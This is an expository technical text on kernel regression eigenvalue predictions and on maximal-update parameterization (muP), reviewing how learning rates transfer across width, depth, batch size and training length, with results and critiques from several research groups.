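They consider rotation-invariant kernels, which include the infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network. When the inputs all have about the same length, such a kernel is close to a power series:

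$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell\ge 0}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell$$

Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along its $i$-th principal direction. Karkada and colleagues propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials, a standard family that is orthogonal for Gaussian data. A polynomial of degree $\alpha_i$ in each direction $i$, with total degree $\ell$, should have the eigenvalue

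$$e_\alpha=c_\ell\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

For a Gaussian kernel with length scale $s$, each factor of direction $i$ multiplies the eigenvalue by $\gamma_i/s^2$. If this ratio is 0.1 for the first direction and 0.01 for the second, a quadratic function of the first direction has the same eigenvalue as a linear function of the second, so kernel regression should learn both at about the same number of examples. The product of the two directions has an eigenvalue ten times smaller and should need more examples.

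The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. A Gaussian kernel with a large length scale has features close to $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and so on, each much smaller than the one before, so the first mode is nearly constant and the second nearly linear. The third is quadratic and must be orthogonal to the constant, which for Gaussian data of variance one gives $(x^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the second Hermite polynomial. Karkada and colleagues proved that their formula becomes exact for Gaussian data in two such limits. For real data, they present it as a falsifiable claim.

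The tests used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), small ImageNet pictures, and CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million artificial images similar to CIFAR-10. The targets included polynomials and real labels, such as vehicles against animals. The eigenvalues went into the same error formula as before. The predictions matched the measured learning curves well, and also the number of examples needed to learn various polynomials on ImageNet, including the constant factors. The same calculation with data that vary equally in every direction gave clearly different curves, so the predictions depend on the covariance matrix.

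The predictions require more input than the paper's title suggests. Karkada and colleagues estimated each target's coefficients from 80,000 labelled images, although they could reuse these coefficients for any kernel. Simpler ways of estimating them often gave badly wrong curves for real labels, so they used a method that corrects for overlaps between the polynomials. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, they also partly evened out the variances in the data and rescaled every image to the same length. Without the rescaling, the Laplace kernel's predictions for real labels did not hold.

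The formula mostly fails where the theory predicts it will. It breaks down when the kernel's length scale is too short, or when a less smooth kernel is used on data dominated by a few directions. It is also less accurate on simpler datasets, whose principal components look less Gaussian. Agreement declined from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST to a table of mushroom characteristics.

Karkada and colleagues also tested networks that learn features. They trained networks with two hidden layers under maximal-update parameterization, each on a single Hermite polynomial of either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, and counted the steps until the error fell below 0.1. The eigenvalues, calculated without training any network, predicted how the polynomials ranked in difficulty. Training time grew as $e_\alpha^{-1/2}$, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn.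 Kernel theory predicts that it would take 100 times as long in the lazy regime. The exponent stayed the same across changes in depth, width, learning rate and batch size, but Karkada and colleagues measured it rather than deriving it.

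## How maximal-update parameterization predicts the learning rate of a wider network

The formulas for test error take a network's features as given, so they can't help researchers choose settings for a network that learns its own. The most important of these settings is usually the learning rate. Training is slow if the rate is too low and diverges if it is too high. Researchers can try dozens of values on a small model, but doing so on a large one takes too much compute, and the small model's best value is usually wrong for the large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, and the widest network performed very badly at the narrowest network's best rate.

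Maximal-update parameterization (muP) is a set of scaling rules that should keep the best learning rate the same at every width. Yang and Hu derived it for SGD while comparing infinite-width limits, and "Tensor Programs V" (2022) extended it to Adam. If the rules work, one can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which is called learning-rate transfer.

### Why wider layers need smaller steps

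Take a hidden layer that receives $n$ numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the layer before, each of a size that doesn't depend on the width. Unit $i$ computes

$$h_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,x_j$$

At initialization the weights are independent and as often negative as positive, so most of the sum $h_i$ cancels, and it grows only as $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of a typical weight. Weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ (variance $1/n$), which standard parameterization already uses, therefore keep $h_i$ the same size at any width.

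Training changes the weights in a much less random way. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $h_i$. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so an early step moves each weight by about $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\Delta W_{ij}\approx-\eta\,\text{sign}(g_i)\,\text{sign}(x_j)$$

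On the same example, the unit's input then changes by

$$\Delta h_i\approx-\eta\,\text{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|$$

Every term in this sum is positive, so nothing cancels and the sum grows as $n$. The learning rate of a hidden layer must therefore fall as $1/n$ to keep the change independent of width. For a different input $x'$, the sum contains $\text{sign}(x_j)\,x'_j$ instead of $|x_j|$, but it still grows as $n$ if the two sets of activations are correlated, which they usually are. The derivation assumes that this correlation lasts through training, which has to be tested empirically.

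The output layer also adds up $n$ terms, so its learning rate must fall as $1/n$ too. Its initial weights must also be smaller than usual, because training pushes the last hidden layer's activations along the output weights, so the terms in that sum also stop cancelling. The output would grow as $\sqrt{n}$ with initial weights of the usual size $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it stays bounded with weights of size $1/n$.

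The embedding layer turns each word or word fragment into a list of $n$ numbers. Each of those numbers depends on a fixed number of weights, however wide the network is, so the Adam learning rate and the scale of the initial weights stay constant.

muP also changes the scaling in attention, which compares a "query" with a "key" by adding up $d$ products, where $d$ is the size of an attention head. At initialization the query and key are nearly independent and the sum grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so the usual design divides by $\sqrt{d}$. Training makes them correlated, and the sum then grows as $d$, so muP divides by $d$ instead.

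The full rules are:

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | Adam learning rate, muP | SGD learning rate, muP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings and biases | constant | constant | constant | proportional to $n$ |
| Hidden layers | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n$ | constant |
| Output layer | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | proportional to $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n$ |

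The version of standard parameterization compared here uses the same learning rate for every layer at every width. The SGD column differs from the Adam column because SGD doesn't rescale the gradients, and under muP the gradients of the embedding and hidden weights shrink as $1/n$.

Published muP tables often look different from this one but describe the same networks. With Adam, one can multiply a layer's weights by a fixed factor wherever the network uses them, divide their initial size and learning rate by that factor, and get the same outputs at every step of training.

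### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose that a transformer of width 256 trains best with Adam at a learning rate of 0.004 in every layer, and that it matches standard parameterization at that width. A model of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so its settings should be:

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate, embeddings | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
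| Learning rate, output layer | 0.004 | 0.00025 |
| Typical initial weight, hidden layers | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Typical initial weight, output layer | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |

If the numbers entering a hidden unit are all of size one, a single Adam step at width 256 and learning rate 0.004 changes their weighted sum by about $256\times0.004$, or roughly 1. At width 4,096, the scaled rate again gives a change of about 1, while the original rate would give about 16.

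Under the attention rule, the divisor changes only when head size changes, so adding more heads of size 64 leaves it at 8. Enlarging each head from 64 to 1,024 raises the divisor to 128, whereas the usual rule gives 32.

Simply lowering the learning rate of every layer doesn't work, as a tiny linear network shows. Let $f(x)=(v\cdot u)\,x$, where the input weights $u$ have entries of size one and the output weights $v$ have entries of the standard size $1/\sqrt{n}$. After one SGD step, the output is

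$$\left(v\cdot u+\eta_v\theta\,u\cdot u+\eta_u\theta\,v\cdot v+\eta_u\eta_v\theta^2\,u\cdot v\right)x$$

Here $\eta_v$ and $\eta_u$ are the two learning rates, and $\theta$ is a number that depends on the example. Because $u\cdot u$ is about $n$, the output grows without bound as the network widens if both rates are 1. If both are $1/n$, the second term stays bounded, but the third term, which comes from training the input weights, shrinks toward zero. Under muP, the entries of $v$ have size $1/n$, with $\eta_v=1/n$ and $\eta_u=n$, and both terms are about $\theta$.

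Yang and colleagues observed the same conflict in transformers. After a few Adam steps in standard parameterization, the outputs and attention scores of wide models blew up, while the embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. A single learning rate low enough to keep the outputs and attention scores stable leaves the embeddings almost untrained. They therefore expected a wide muP model to outperform a standard one even when the standard model's learning rate was carefully tuned, and it did at width 8,192.

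### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

Fix the data, the number of training steps and all other settings, and let $\mathcal{L}_n(\eta)$ be the training loss that a muP network of width $n$ reaches with base learning rate $\eta$. As the width grows, the whole training process approaches a limit in which every layer learns, so $\mathcal{L}_n$ approaches a fixed curve and its lowest point settles down:

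$$\eta^*_n=\arg\min_\eta\mathcal{L}_n(\eta)\;\longrightarrow\;\eta^*_\infty$$

The same should hold for other settings, such as the initial scale of the weights. Yang and colleagues argue that muP is the only parameterization of its kind with this property. In any other parameterization that learns features, at least one layer barely changes at infinite width, so that layer's learning rate no longer matters in the limit, though it does in a real network.

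The exponents in the rules are not fitted to data, but finding the best learning rate still requires a search on a small model.

The theory also doesn't give the width at which the best learning rate settles. This matters because transfer is useful only if a small model has the same best learning rate as a large one but a higher loss. If the losses were equal, there would be no reason to train the large model. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the best settings converged quickly with width and the loss slowly. They call this a theoretical puzzle and leave the explanation to future work. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, credit Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof of transfer, which covers linear networks.

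The derivation also assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, whereas real runs usually have far more steps than units in a layer. It concerns the training loss, so it doesn't cover settings used mainly to prevent overfitting. Yang and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay did not transfer well, and they chose settings by hand for fine-tuning on small datasets.

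### The original tests

They tested this most directly by training networks of many widths at many learning rates. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best rate under muP was stable from width 128 to 8,192. It was also stable for transformers trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles, where wider models always reached a lower loss. The best output multiplier, initial scale and learning-rate schedule also held across widths. When the best value shifted slightly, the effect on the loss was usually very small.

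In the sweeps, transfer was generally reliable if the small model had a width of at least 256 and trained for at least 5,000 steps. It worked less well with tanh than with rectified linear units, and very small attention heads made the results noisy. Initializing the output layer at zero helped, because otherwise the random output of an untrained muP network shrinks with width and is much larger in the small model than in the wide one.

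Yang and colleagues then tuned small models and applied the settings to larger ones, without trying any alternatives on the larger ones:

| Small model | Large model | Baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million parameters | Translation model, 40 million | Tuning the large model directly with the same compute | Median score 35.33, against 35.00 |
| 15 million | Translation model, 211 million | Published default settings | Median score 26.34, against 26.40 |
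| 13 million | BERT-large, 350 million | Published default settings | Test loss 1.683, against 1.731 |
| 40 million | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | A new run with the original settings | Validation loss 1.98, against 2.03 |

(The translation scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, and higher is better.)

The first comparison is the fairest, because both methods had the same budget and the researchers repeated the whole search 25 times. The budget allowed only five trials on the large model, against 64 on the small one. The main benefit of transfer was reliability. In an unlucky search, at the 25th percentile, transfer scored 35.27 and direct tuning scored 33.62. When the researchers copied settings from a small model in standard parameterization, the large model diverged, as did the second translation model and BERT, a language model that fills in missing words.

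For BERT, the researchers tried 256 random combinations of settings on the small model. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They used the resulting settings for both BERT-large and the 110-million-parameter BERT-base, whose test loss fell from 1.995 to 1.970. The small model was shallower as well as narrower, so this test went beyond the theory, which covers only width.

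The GPT-3 test used widths of 256 and 4,096. The search took 467 runs on the small model, 350 of them with 4 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and 117 with 16 billion. A transformer's training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so as a share of the full run with 300 billion tokens, the search cost

$$\frac{0.04\times(350\times4+117\times16)}{6.7\times300}\approx0.07$$

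with parameters and tokens in billions. The resulting model performed about as well on most tasks as the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

However, the two runs differed in three other ways, any of which could explain part of the improvement. The new run with the original settings mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions. The muP run diverged repeatedly at 16-bit precision, so the researchers switched it to 32-bit while the baseline stayed at 16-bit. The two runs also lowered their learning rates on different schedules. More importantly, nobody tried other learning rates on the full-size BERT or GPT-3 models, so these results show that the transferred settings were good, but not that they were the best.

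### Tests by other groups

Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, ran an early outside test in *Cerebras-GPT*. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its base learning rate of 0.006 for five larger models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. They also trained models of the same sizes in standard parameterization, with learning rates similar to those in earlier work. The muP models' losses averaged 0.43% below the trend line for the standard models. The standard models' losses scattered around that line by 0.66%, while the muP models' losses scattered by only 0.04%.

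The second figure very likely involved some luck, because five models scattered by only 0.04%, while the same paper reports that repeating a run with a different random seed changes the loss by about 0.35%. The standard models also had the lower loss at 256 million and 2.7 billion parameters, where the researchers think they happened to choose very good settings. As in the GPT-3 test, the researchers did not search for the best learning rate of the large models.

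Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer*, did look for it, by sweeping the learning rate at every size. The largest experiment used transformers with 12 layers, trained on about 190 billion tokens. The table gives the validation loss at each base learning rate:

| Parameters | Width | 0.0039 | 0.0156 | 0.0625 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | 128 | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
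| 40 million | 512 | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2,048 | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 8,192 | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

The best of the three rates was the same for all four models. This is strong evidence that the prediction holds approximately, but the rates are a factor of four apart, so the test could miss a gradual shift. If we fit a parabola to each row's three losses (with the rate on a logarithmic scale), the estimated best rate is about 2.4 times higher at width 8,192 than at width 128. Lingle also saw a slight drift in the best rate when testing rates only a factor of two apart.

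That drift is small compared with the one in standard parameterization. In separate experiments with 24 layers, Lingle's standard models did best at learning rates of 0.0156, 0.0039 and 0.00098 for widths of 128, 512 and 2,048. The best rate fell fourfold with each fourfold increase in width, as the $1/n$ rule for hidden layers suggests. The last value was the lowest that Lingle tried, so the true best rate at that width may be lower. At every size, the best muP model also had a lower loss than the best standard one.

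Lingle then varied the design of the 24-layer muP models one feature at a time. Transfer worked with biases, a cosine learning-rate schedule, several newer activation functions, and attention heads that share keys and values. It failed with trainable scale factors in the normalization layers, which keep activations at a standard size, and with a common form of weight decay. It also failed at first for Lion, an alternative to Adam, and for the usual attention scaling. The small model's best rate did transfer for Lion once Lingle averaged over three random seeds, and for the attention scaling once the runs also used higher numerical precision. In most of these failures, the larger models had the same best learning rate and only the smallest model's was different. This fits a theory that is exact only in the limit of large width.

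Many recent language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and so uses only a small share of the model's parameters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, adapted muP to such models and to Muon, a newer optimizer. With muP, the best learning rate stayed the same from 0.6 billion to 31 billion total parameters, an eightfold increase in width, whereas it shifted with standard parameterization. They report similar transfer for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. These runs were short, with only 1.3 billion tokens for the mixture-of-experts models. In a test with up to 100 billion tokens, models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters still had nearly the same best rate. Kim and colleagues increased the number of experts along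 with the width, so their effects can't be separated.

Seo and colleagues tested muP on models that combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which carry a running memory through the text. State-space blocks violate the conditions of the mathematical framework behind muP, so the theory doesn't cover these models. Other researchers had derived special scaling rules for state-space models at infinite width. In 2,000-step runs on seven architectures, the best learning rate under plain muP stayed the same across widths from 256 to 1,024. It changed with width in all seven under standard parameterization, and in all six that contained state-space blocks under the special rules. The rates tried were about a factor of three apart, so this test was coarse too. With plain muP, the best rate also stayed the same between 4 and 32 layers.

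muP's learning rate prediction held on hybrid models, but its derivation can't fully explain why. The standard check for muP is whether activations stay the same size as the network widens. Every parameterization failed this check on the hybrid models, including plain muP, yet plain muP's learning rate still transferred.

### A fitted law that did better

muP has a purely empirical rival. One can keep standard parameterization, measure the best learning rate for several combinations of model size and data, and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and obtained

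$$\eta^*=38.46\;N^{-0.222}\,D^{-0.351}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. To compare this with muP, they also tuned the learning rate and initial scale of a 2-billion-parameter muP model. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using settings from each method. At both sizes, the model with the fitted learning rate did clearly better on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and it stayed ahead through most or all of training.

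This is the most serious negative result so far, although it tests more than the width rules. The muP setup also relied on a rule for longer training, since its search covered only about 200 billion tokens, and on a rule for weight decay. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it also used a rule for depth. If any of these rules was wrong, the muP model would have performed worse even if the width rules were correct. Zhou and colleagues also did not sweep the learning rate of the large models, so it is unclear how far each method's learning rate was from the best value.

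Starting from the fitted learning rate, they also searched for a separate best rate for the embeddings, the output layer, the hidden layers and the component that assigns tokens to experts. Each was close to the shared rate, and using separate rates made no visible difference to the loss. They took this as evidence against muP's basic premise. The result suggests that the conflict between layers in standard parameterization matters less in practice than the derivation implies, at least at these sizes. However, fitting the law's exponents takes many training runs, and the exponents may not hold for a different architecture or dataset.

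### Depth

The rules for width leave the learning rate free to shift when the number of layers changes. In a residual network, each block adds something to a running total, so a similar argument applies. Scale the output of each of the $L$ blocks by a power of the depth:

$$h^{\ell+1}=h^\ell+L^{-\alpha}\,\mathcal{F}_\ell(h^\ell)$$

Random contributions from $L$ blocks add up to about $\sqrt{L}$, so $\alpha=1/2$ is enough to keep the total stable at initialization. Training changes these contributions in similar directions, so the changes add up to about $L$. With $\alpha=1/2$, the learning rate of the hidden layers must therefore also fall as $1/\sqrt{L}$. With $\alpha=1$, the scaling of the blocks already offsets this growth, so the Adam learning rate needs no correction for depth.

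Theorists disagree about which value is better. Yang and others earlier favoured $\alpha=1/2$ and argued that true transfer across depth was impossible. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for $\alpha=1$ and call the resulting rules CompleteP. They say that with any smaller value, each block of a very deep network changes so little that it acts almost like its linear approximation. The individual layers are then close to the lazy regime, even though the network as a whole learns features.

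They trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens. The best learning rate and the best initial scale were stable across depths only with $\alpha=1$. They then trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using a compute budget efficiently. The loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate in these runs, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses without new tuning. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than plain muP to reach the same loss in a model with the best shape, and 34.4% less in a model with 179 layers.

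Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) could not reproduce the difference between the two values in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*. After correcting what they regard as small errors in CompleteP, they found that the learning rate transferred across depth with both values, and their largest model had a slightly lower loss with $\alpha=1/2$. They point out that the code released with CompleteP did not follow the paper's own rule for one of Adam's settings. The evidence that learning rates can transfer across depth is therefore fairly good, but it does not settle which rule is right.

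### Batch size and training length

A change in batch size also shifts the best learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct for this by treating training as a random walk with a slight drift. Suppose the batch becomes four times larger and the total amount of data stays the same. There are then a quarter as many steps, and the noise in each gradient halves. The correction is to double the learning rate:

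- The random part of training depends on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, and $\frac{1}{4}\times2^2=1$.
- Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which is mostly noise, so the useful part of each step doubles when the noise halves and doubles again with the learning rate. Over a quarter as many steps, the total is again unchanged.

In general, multiplying the batch size by $\kappa$ requires multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, and also the weight decay in the usual implementation of Adam. The best learning rate transferred across batch sizes only with this correction. Lingle applied the same rule to the learning rate with batches four times smaller and four times larger, and transfer worked in both cases.

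Longer training is a bigger problem, because the best learning rate falls as the number of tokens rises. Yang and colleagues reported that settings transfer across training time, and their random searches with 4 billion and 16 billion tokens gave similar results. Later experiments with finer measurements don't support this as a general rule. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best rate did not carry over to longer runs at a fixed batch size, and Kim and colleagues found that it drifted down even between 40 billion and 100 billion tokens. The theory compares different widths after the same number of steps, so these results don't contradict it.

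Researchers have proposed several conflicting corrections to the learning rate for longer training. The random-walk argument keeps the number of steps times the squared learning rate constant, so with 20 times as much data, the rate would have to be divided by 4.5. With the exponent fitted by Zhou and colleagues, it would be divided by only 2.9. Kim and colleagues fit a new line for each project. They use muP to transfer the rate across widths and extrapolate it to longer training from a series of measurements on a small model.

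With rules for all these dimensions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues could tune the settings of 13 kinds of component separately in a 50-million-parameter model and transfer them to a run with about 600 times as much compute. At that scale, training was 1.32 times as fast with the separate settings as with the best shared ones. This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that separate learning rates make no difference. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned many other settings, including initial scales and weight decay, so the gain may have come from those.

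### Use in large models

The best-documented large model trained with muP is from Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and has 155 billion total parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Kim and colleagues tuned a model a quarter as wide on up to about 500 billion tokens, then extrapolated the best learning rate to 10 trillion tokens, which gave 0.000385. The full run used about 98 times as much compute as all the tuning runs together. Its loss had no sudden spikes, and the model scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than two comparable open models trained with similar or more compute.

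Here muP helped set the learning rate of an expensive run that the company did not intend to repeat. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check whether the rate was the best, because a sweep at that scale would cost too much. A stable run with good results mainly shows that the learning rate was not badly wrong. The result also depends on a twentyfold extrapolation in training length, which comes from a fit rather than from muP.

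muP lets researchers compare models of different sizes without tuning each one. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, studies language models that pass text through the same layers several times. The experimenters tuned the learning rate at width 128 and used muP to set it for the larger models, after checking on four-layer models that the rate transferred.

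Use of muP is far from universal. Cerebras used standard parameterization for its main Cerebras-GPT series, including the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and released muP models as an additional set. Lingle wrote that muP was not yet widely used and suggested that this might be because it is complex, has many variants and rests on difficult theory. It is easy to implement incorrectly, and even specialists have had to correct each other's tables and code. According to Seo and colleagues, developers of commercial hybrid models generally still tune each size separately. The developers of Falcon-H1, a family of hybrid models with up to 34 billion parameters, did tune 35 separate multipliers, but they did so to stabilize training and improve performance, not to transfer settings from small models to large ones.

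## Why learning-rate transfer works when the theory's assumptions fail

Hybrid models are not the only case in which muP works outside the conditions of its derivation. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, list three assumptions behind the rules, and ordinary language-model training breaks all of them:

- **Few steps.** The derivation takes the width to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. Kalra and Barkeshli's own transformers trained for 10,000 steps at widths of 128 to 2,048.
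- **Full alignment.** Each weight update has to line up with the activations it acts on, so that the $n$ terms in a unit's sum add up without cancelling. This is where the $1/n$ rule comes from.
- **Fixed data.** The narrow and wide models have to train on the same amount of data. Developers usually give larger models more, often in proportion to the number of parameters. At fixed depth, a model 16 times as wide has roughly 256 times as many parameters, so it would also train for about 256 times as many steps at the same batch size.

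### Alignment during training

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the alignment directly. Suppose that a layer with weights $W$ turns a batch of inputs $X$ into outputs $Y=WX$, and that one training step changes the weights by $\Delta W$. The update alignment is

$$\alpha_{\Delta W}=\frac{\|\Delta W X\|}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|X\|}$$

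where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the update points exactly along the inputs, and 0 if it is perpendicular to them. The weight alignment $\alpha_W$ has the same definition with $W$ in place of $\Delta W$. It follows that

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|}=\frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

The left side is the relative change in the layer's output, which should be the same at every width for a given base learning rate. The right side is the alignment ratio times the relative update size.

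Initial weights are random, so $\alpha_W$ starts at about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The derivation of muP assumes that $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ does not depend on width. The alignment ratio then grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the relative update must shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ to compensate. Under Adam, the first relative update is about $\eta\sqrt{n}$, so $\eta$ must scale as $1/n$, which is the muP rule.

Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style transformers for 20,000 steps on 21 billion tokens. muP's assumptions imply an alignment ratio of about 11 at width 128 and 45 at width 2,048. The measured ratio depended on width at the start of training but soon fell to about one at both widths. Halfway through training, it was close to one in every layer.

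The likely cause is the batch size. Each example in the batch contributes to the update, and its contribution points along its own input, so it has a large effect on that example's output. The other examples' contributions overlap with that input only by chance, by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ each, where $n$ is the layer's input dimension. But in a batch of $B$ examples there are $B-1$ of them, and with random signs they add up to roughly $\sqrt{B/n}$ times the example's own effect. When $B$ is much larger than $n$, this interference dominates, and the update is hardly better aligned with the inputs than a random matrix would be. In a language model every token counts as an example, so $B$ was about a million in these runs, while $n$ was at most 6,144.

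This argument alone would make the assumption fail from the first step. It holds briefly because different examples push the weights in similar directions early on. In a simplified model with one unit, Kosson and colleagues obtained

$$\alpha_{\Delta W}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{B}+\frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the squared size of the average gradient divided by the variance of the individual gradients. With $\varphi=0.1$ and weights still at their initial alignment, the alignment ratio is 3.6 at width 128 and 13.7 at width 2,048, nearly the fourfold difference that muP assumes. As $\varphi$ falls to zero, both ratios fall to one.

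Everett and colleagues (2024) had already found incomplete alignment, though with a different pattern over time. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, that study found that alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete. This doesn't contradict the result from Kosson and colleagues, who measured single steps, whereas Everett and colleagues measured the total change in the weights since the start of training.

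### How weight decay overrides the rule

Kosson and colleagues argue that learning-rate transfer often succeeds under muP because weight decay undoes muP's scaling. If the alignment ratio is about one at every width, transfer needs the relative update to be the same at every width too. muP alone makes it smaller in wider models, which should make transfer fail.

AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. If $\rho$ is the typical size of a weight, the decay lowers $\rho^2$ by about $2\eta\lambda\rho^2$ per step. Updates in random directions raise it by $\eta^2$. The two balance when

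$$\rho^2=\frac{\eta}{2\lambda},\qquad \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}\approx\frac{\eta}{\rho}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

In this equilibrium the initial weights no longer matter, and the relative update depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$.

When muP divides the learning rate by 16, there are two ways to treat the decay. Standard weight decay leaves $\lambda$ alone, so the product falls by 16 as well. Independent weight decay multiplies $\lambda$ by 16 and keeps the product the same. For a base learning rate of 0.008, the simplified model gives the following values (ignoring warmup, the usual gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training):

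| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, standard decay | Width 2,048, independent decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate $\eta$ | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Decay strength $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Relative update, first step | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Relative update, equilibrium | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With standard weight decay, the wide model's relative updates stay four times smaller than the narrow model's throughout training. This is the ratio muP prescribes, and it is correct at the start but wrong for most of the run. With independent weight decay, the wide model's updates start four times smaller and end up equal to the narrow model's, which roughly follows the measured alignment ratio.

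The learning-rate sweeps agree with this. The table shows the best base learning rate at each width, on a grid with steps of a factor of two:

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With standard decay, the best base rate rose eightfold, so the rate the optimizer actually used fell only by half, where muP would have cut it by a factor of 16. This may be why transfer failed in Lingle's runs with a common form of weight decay. Other groups had also found that transfer works best with independent decay, and Kosson and colleagues offer a reason. Independent decay made the best rate easier to predict from a small model, but the choice of decay hardly affects the quality of a well-tuned model.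 At width 2,048, the best loss was 2.801 with independent decay and 2.798 with standard decay.

Without weight decay, the weights keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate. The learning rate then cancels out of the update's size relative to the weights, so this relative size becomes similar across widths late in training. Kosson and colleagues think this is why transfer partly works without weight decay.

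Their cleanest test removed weight decay and used a modified optimizer to hold the size of the weights at its initial value, so that the learning rate directly set the relative update. In runs of 100 steps, the best relative update fell with width, much as muP predicts. With the same architecture and optimizer, it hardly changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, so muP's rule was roughly right only for very short training.

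The evidence from image models is more mixed. For 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet, transfer was better with independent decay than with standard decay, but the best rate still shifted with width. As width increased, the best rate fell when judged by training loss and rose when judged by validation loss. This suggests that a high learning rate also helped by limiting overfitting, an effect that alignment can't explain.

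### Replacing muP with a longer warmup

If weight decay cancels muP's scaling late in training, the scaling matters only early on, when it acts like an additional warmup. The first relative update of a wide model trained with muP and independent weight decay is 16 times smaller than that of the same model trained with the unscaled learning rate and the same product $\eta\lambda$. This difference disappears as the weights approach equilibrium.

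To test this, Kosson and colleagues replaced muP's scaling with several warmup schedules. All the runs already had a linear warmup over the first 10% of training. The two extra schedules divide the initial learning rate by the width ratio, which is 16 in the widest model, and then raise it roughly exponentially. One raises it over half of the run, and the other follows the decay of the initial weights.

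| Method | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 512 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Loss at width 2,048 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| muP with independent decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.792 |
| No muP, 10% linear warmup | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.785 |
| No muP, 50% linear warmup | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.808 |
| No muP, extra warmup tied to decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.800 |
| No muP, extra exponential warmup | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.808 |

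Both extra warmup schedules restored transfer, but lengthening the linear warmup did not. Kosson and colleagues suspect that a linear schedule rises too fast at first, before the alignment ratio has time to fall. muP still worked slightly better at high learning rates, and they say only that extra warmup can "sometimes" replace muP. The residual networks didn't need the extra warmup.

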